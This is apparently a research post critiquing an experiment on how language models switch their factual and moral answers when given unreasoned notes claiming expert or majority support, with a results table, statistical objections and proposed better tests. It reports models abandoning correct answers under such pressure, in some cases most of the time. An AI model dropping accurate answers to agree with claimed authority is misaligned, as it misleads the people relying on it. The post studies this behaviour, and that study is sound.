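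The researchers added a note before the question saying that experts or a majority favoured one option. The notes came in three strengths, gave no reasons, and pointed either towards the labelled answer or away from it. The experiment used three versions of the system prompt and produced 972,000 responses.

Their measure compares two rates. Beneficial compliance is how often a model corrects an initially wrong answer when the note favours the labelled one. Harmful compliance is how often it abandons an initially correct answer when the note favours the other option. The compliance ratio is

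ratio = beneficial compliance / harmful compliance

so a ratio above 1 means that the model accepts corrections more readily than it accepts errors. The table shows the results for the strongest notes and the basic system prompt:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Factual ratio | Moral accuracy | Moral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 |
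| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 0.92 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 1.04 |

Beneficial compliance averaged 40.2% on factual questions and 36.8% on moral ones, while harmful compliance averaged 31.8% and 37.1%, respectively. The factual ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance, 1.58, is an average of nine ratios, and a few large ones raise it. Dividing the average rates gives 1.26. The difference between the factual and moral ratios was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

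Asking the models to reason briefly raised both moral rates to about 51%. Telling them not to conform to outside opinion lowered both to about 17%, much as instructions against deference reduced useful updating in the exam-question experiments. Kim and Flanigan infer that models lack a stable reference point for moral questions and yield to pressure in either direction.

#### Why a ratio near 1 is expected

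The moral accuracy column suggests a simpler explanation. The labels were split evenly between the two options, so an accuracy of 50.3% means the models' first answers had almost no overall relation to the labels.

Both rates in the ratio also measure how often the model changes its first answer to agree with a note that contradicts it. They differ only in whether that first answer matched the label. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers, they split those answers into two essentially random groups. The model should then change its answer equally often in both groups, and the ratio will be about 1 however well or badly the model evaluates moral advice.

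On factual questions too, the ratio can exceed 1 without the model recognising which notes are helpful, because models are often more confident when they are right. Suppose a note lowers the log-odds of the first answer by 2, whether the note is helpful or misleading. A correct answer that starts with log-odds of 3 then changes 27% of the time, while a wrong one that starts with log-odds of 1 changes 73% of the time. The same shift therefore gives a ratio of 2.7.

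The pattern across models partly fits this account. The two smallest Llama models scored close to chance on the factual questions, and their factual ratios were close to 1. The Qwen models don't fit, because they answered more than 70% of the factual questions correctly but had ratios below 1.

Accuracy near 50% is also surprising for these models. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023), GPT-4 classified 96% of individual justice items and 92.5% of deontology items correctly, though the samples were small and the prompts explained the task, with worked examples for the justice items. In *JETHICS* (2025), which uses a Japanese dataset with similar categories, GPT-4o scored 94.3% on commonsense morality when given eight examples. It is unlikely that the same model can't answer such questions. The way the new experiment presented or scored the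 items probably caused a mismatch between the labels and the models' judgments.

#### The confidence and consensus checks

Kim and Flanigan considered whether the moral questions were simply harder. Among answers to which a model gave a probability above 90%, harmful compliance was 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. So confident moral answers were easier to overturn, at least with seven models pooled. But this check reports only harmful compliance, so it doesn't measure the ratio. Pooling may also mislead, because many of the confident answers could come from one model that is both confident and compliant.

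For the other check, they kept only items on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. The moral ratio was 0.94, and they concluded that ambiguity couldn't explain the result. Yet only 12,390 of the 24,282 moral answers in this subset (51%) matched the label. Because the models still disagreed with the labels about half the time, near-equal rates are just as predictable here as in the full set.

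The subset contains about two thirds of the moral items. If each model had answered at random, at least seven of the nine would have agreed on only 18% of them. The models therefore shared either moral views that the labels didn't capture or a preference for one option letter. A preference for "A" would produce both high agreement and 50% accuracy. Reporting how often each model chose "A" would help distinguish these explanations.

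The experiment shows that notes without reasons can overturn many moral answers. Harmful compliance ranged from 10.4% in Llama 3.1 70B to 68.2% in GPT-4o mini. It is still unclear whether good advice has more effect than bad advice. A better test would use moral items that the models usually answer in line with the labels, and compare right and wrong first answers that were given with equal confidence.

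Making a model's verdicts steadier wouldn't answer the question either. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to produce better moral arguments, as judged by the model itself. Reversing the order of the options then changed 6.6% of its verdicts on difficult cases, down from 14.3% before training. But when a dispute was told from each side in turn, the model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before.

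An experimenter can test whether a model discriminates between planted norms without relying on a set of moral labels. One set of direction-flipped pairs would concern harmless customs, such as when guests should leave a dinner, and another cruelty, such as kicking sleeping dogs. The two sets of stories would need similar baselines. If both sets shifted the log-odds equally, local approval would carry the same weight in the model's verdicts whether or not anyone got hurt.
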